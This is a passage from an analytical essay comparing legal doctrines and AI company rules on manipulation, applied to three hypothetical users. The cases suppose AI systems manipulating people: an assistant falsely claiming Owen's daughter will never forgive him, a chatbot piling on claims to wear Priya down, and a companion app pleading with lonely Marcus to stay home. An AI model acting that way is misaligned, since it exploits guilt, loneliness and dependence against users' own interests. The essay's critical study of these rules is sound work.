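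The judges didn't think Miss Skinner had tricked Miss Allcard or wanted the money for herself. The pressure came from the vows and the rules. But they held that the gift was open to challenge, because Miss Allcard had been under such strong influence and had no independent advice. She lost only because a majority thought she had waited too long to challenge it. The doctrine can therefore apply when there is no manipulator in the usual sense, just as Callan and Arena's account of indoctrination can. Of the philosophers' accounts, Patricia Greenspan's is the closest to the doctrine, because she thinks wrongful manipulation violates the terms of a relationship.

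Independent advice doesn't always show that a person acted freely. In *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge* (2001), about wives who had put up their homes as security for their husbands' debts, the House of Lords said that a person can understand a transaction fully and still be acting under someone's influence. It also said that ordinary transactions, such as a moderate birthday present, don't need an explanation.

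### Three cases

Suppose that in January Owen tells his AI assistant that he wants to quit gambling, and asks it to remind him if he wavers. In March he asks for the odds on a football match, and the assistant mentions what he said in January. None of the rules forbids this, because the reminder is true and he asked for it.

If Owen answers that he has changed his mind, the company documents still give roughly the same guidance. Anthropic wants Claude to express concern about a risky choice and then respect it. On Mowshowitz's reading, OpenAI's model should use a person's history but not let it override their current request. So the assistant would probably give Owen the odds. He might reasonably wish in May that it had refused, since he made the January request to guard against a day like this. If an assistant always follows the latest request, it is hard for people to use it to hold themselves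 to earlier decisions.

The rules lead to different results if the assistant instead tells Owen, with no reason to believe it, that his daughter will never forgive him. Anthropic's constitution forbids this, because the claim is unfounded and exploits his guilt. Article 5 almost certainly allows it, for the same reason it allows the chatbot for smokers. Sunstein could call it manipulative, but it takes nothing from Owen. The doctrine of undue influence doesn't apply, because there is no gift or contract to cancel.

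In the second case, Priya believes that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour, and she asks a chatbot whether this is true. The chatbot explains how condensation forms behind jet engines and answers her objections. Again, every rule allows this. Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to be wary of promoting its own views, but does not tell it to avoid saying that something is false.

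It is less clear what the chatbot should do if Priya mentions the theory in passing while asking about tomatoes. Correcting her in one sentence seems compatible with respecting her conclusions, but arguing for 15 minutes does not. The number of claims also matters, as it did in the debating experiments. If a chatbot gave Priya 40 true claims because that many would wear her down, each one would count as evidence, which the constitution permits. The tactic might still break the constitution's rule about disclosure, since the chatbot could hardly be comfortable explaining why it chose 40.

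Under Google DeepMind's threshold, however, success at debunking is some evidence of a dangerous capability, even when the conversation itself is a good one. A chatbot that can talk Priya out of a theory might talk someone else into one if it had other instructions, as happened in the experiments on conspiracy beliefs. Article 5 also wouldn't apply to a chatbot that promoted the theory dishonestly unless it led Priya to a harmful decision, such as refusing medical treatment, because a false belief alone doesn't meet Article 5's threshold.

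The third case involves a companion app. Marcus, who is 40 and lives alone, pays £15 a month to talk to it. Whenever he says he is going out to see friends, the companion tells him how lonely it will be, and he often stays in.

Anthropic's constitution is the clearest on this. It describes flattery and fostering isolation as corrosive, and says Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. A business may give Claude another name and personality, but may not have it use deceptive tactics that could harm users. OpenAI's commitments to human agency support similar limits. However, a test that looks only for hidden influence could miss a product's pleading, which is quite open, unless the test also covers a company hiding why its product pleads.

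Under Article 5, the outcome depends on whether the harm is significant. Missing one evening with friends is not a significant harm, but months of isolation might be, and the Commission's guidelines recognise that emotional dependence on a companion app can lead to serious psychological harm. If Marcus were 14, a regulator could rely on the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities instead. At 40, his loneliness might count as a "specific social situation" under that ban, though this is uncertain.

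Sunstein's right fits Marcus's case better than any other rule in law, because the company gains his time and money through the companion's pleading. The father who wants a visit pleads in much the same way, but he doesn't charge a subscription. Undue influence fits Marcus's relationship with the companion, but a payment of £15 a month hardly calls for an explanation. If he spent his savings on upgrades, a court might ask whether he had talked to anyone else first. It would also have to decide whether his trust in the software counted as trust in the company.

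The table leaves out Google DeepMind's threshold, which doesn't judge single conversations.

| Rule | False guilt to stop Owen gambling | Evidence against Priya's theory | Companion that pleads with Marcus to stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's constitution | Forbids | Allows | Forbids |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Probably forbids | Allows | Probably forbids |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Allows | Allows | Forbids if significant harm is likely |
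| Sunstein's right | Probably allows | Allows | Probably forbids |
| Undue influence | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Applies only to a large gift or purchase |

### Later values

Suppose that after three years Marcus no longer wants to see his friends. He finds them tiring, and says he is happy. He may never have made a decision that a regulator could call harmful, and he doesn't feel he has lost anything. The legal rules depend on a harmful decision or a loss, so they could easily fail to cover a change in what he cares about.

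The company documents come closer. Anthropic's constitution says that when someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should show that it cares about the person having other sources of support. That would help keep Marcus in touch with people who might change his mind. Encouraging independent thinking, or strengthening his ability to choose for himself, could also make his values easier to revise. But neither company's document makes the range of his future values a separate goal. Both rely heavily on what he would want or endorse, which is what the companion has been changing. The documents are also promises companies make about their own products, and the companies can rewrite them.

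The law of undue influence protects only property, but it offers a more concrete check, which is whether the weaker party had anyone independent to talk to. In Marc Galanter's study of the Unification Church, guests who didn't join had stronger ties to people outside the group, which suggests that this is a good question. A regulator could similarly find out whether people who have used a companion app for a year still take their problems to anyone else. The answer would show whether Marcus still hears from people who don't share the companion's interest in keeping him at home, though not what values he could still come to hold.
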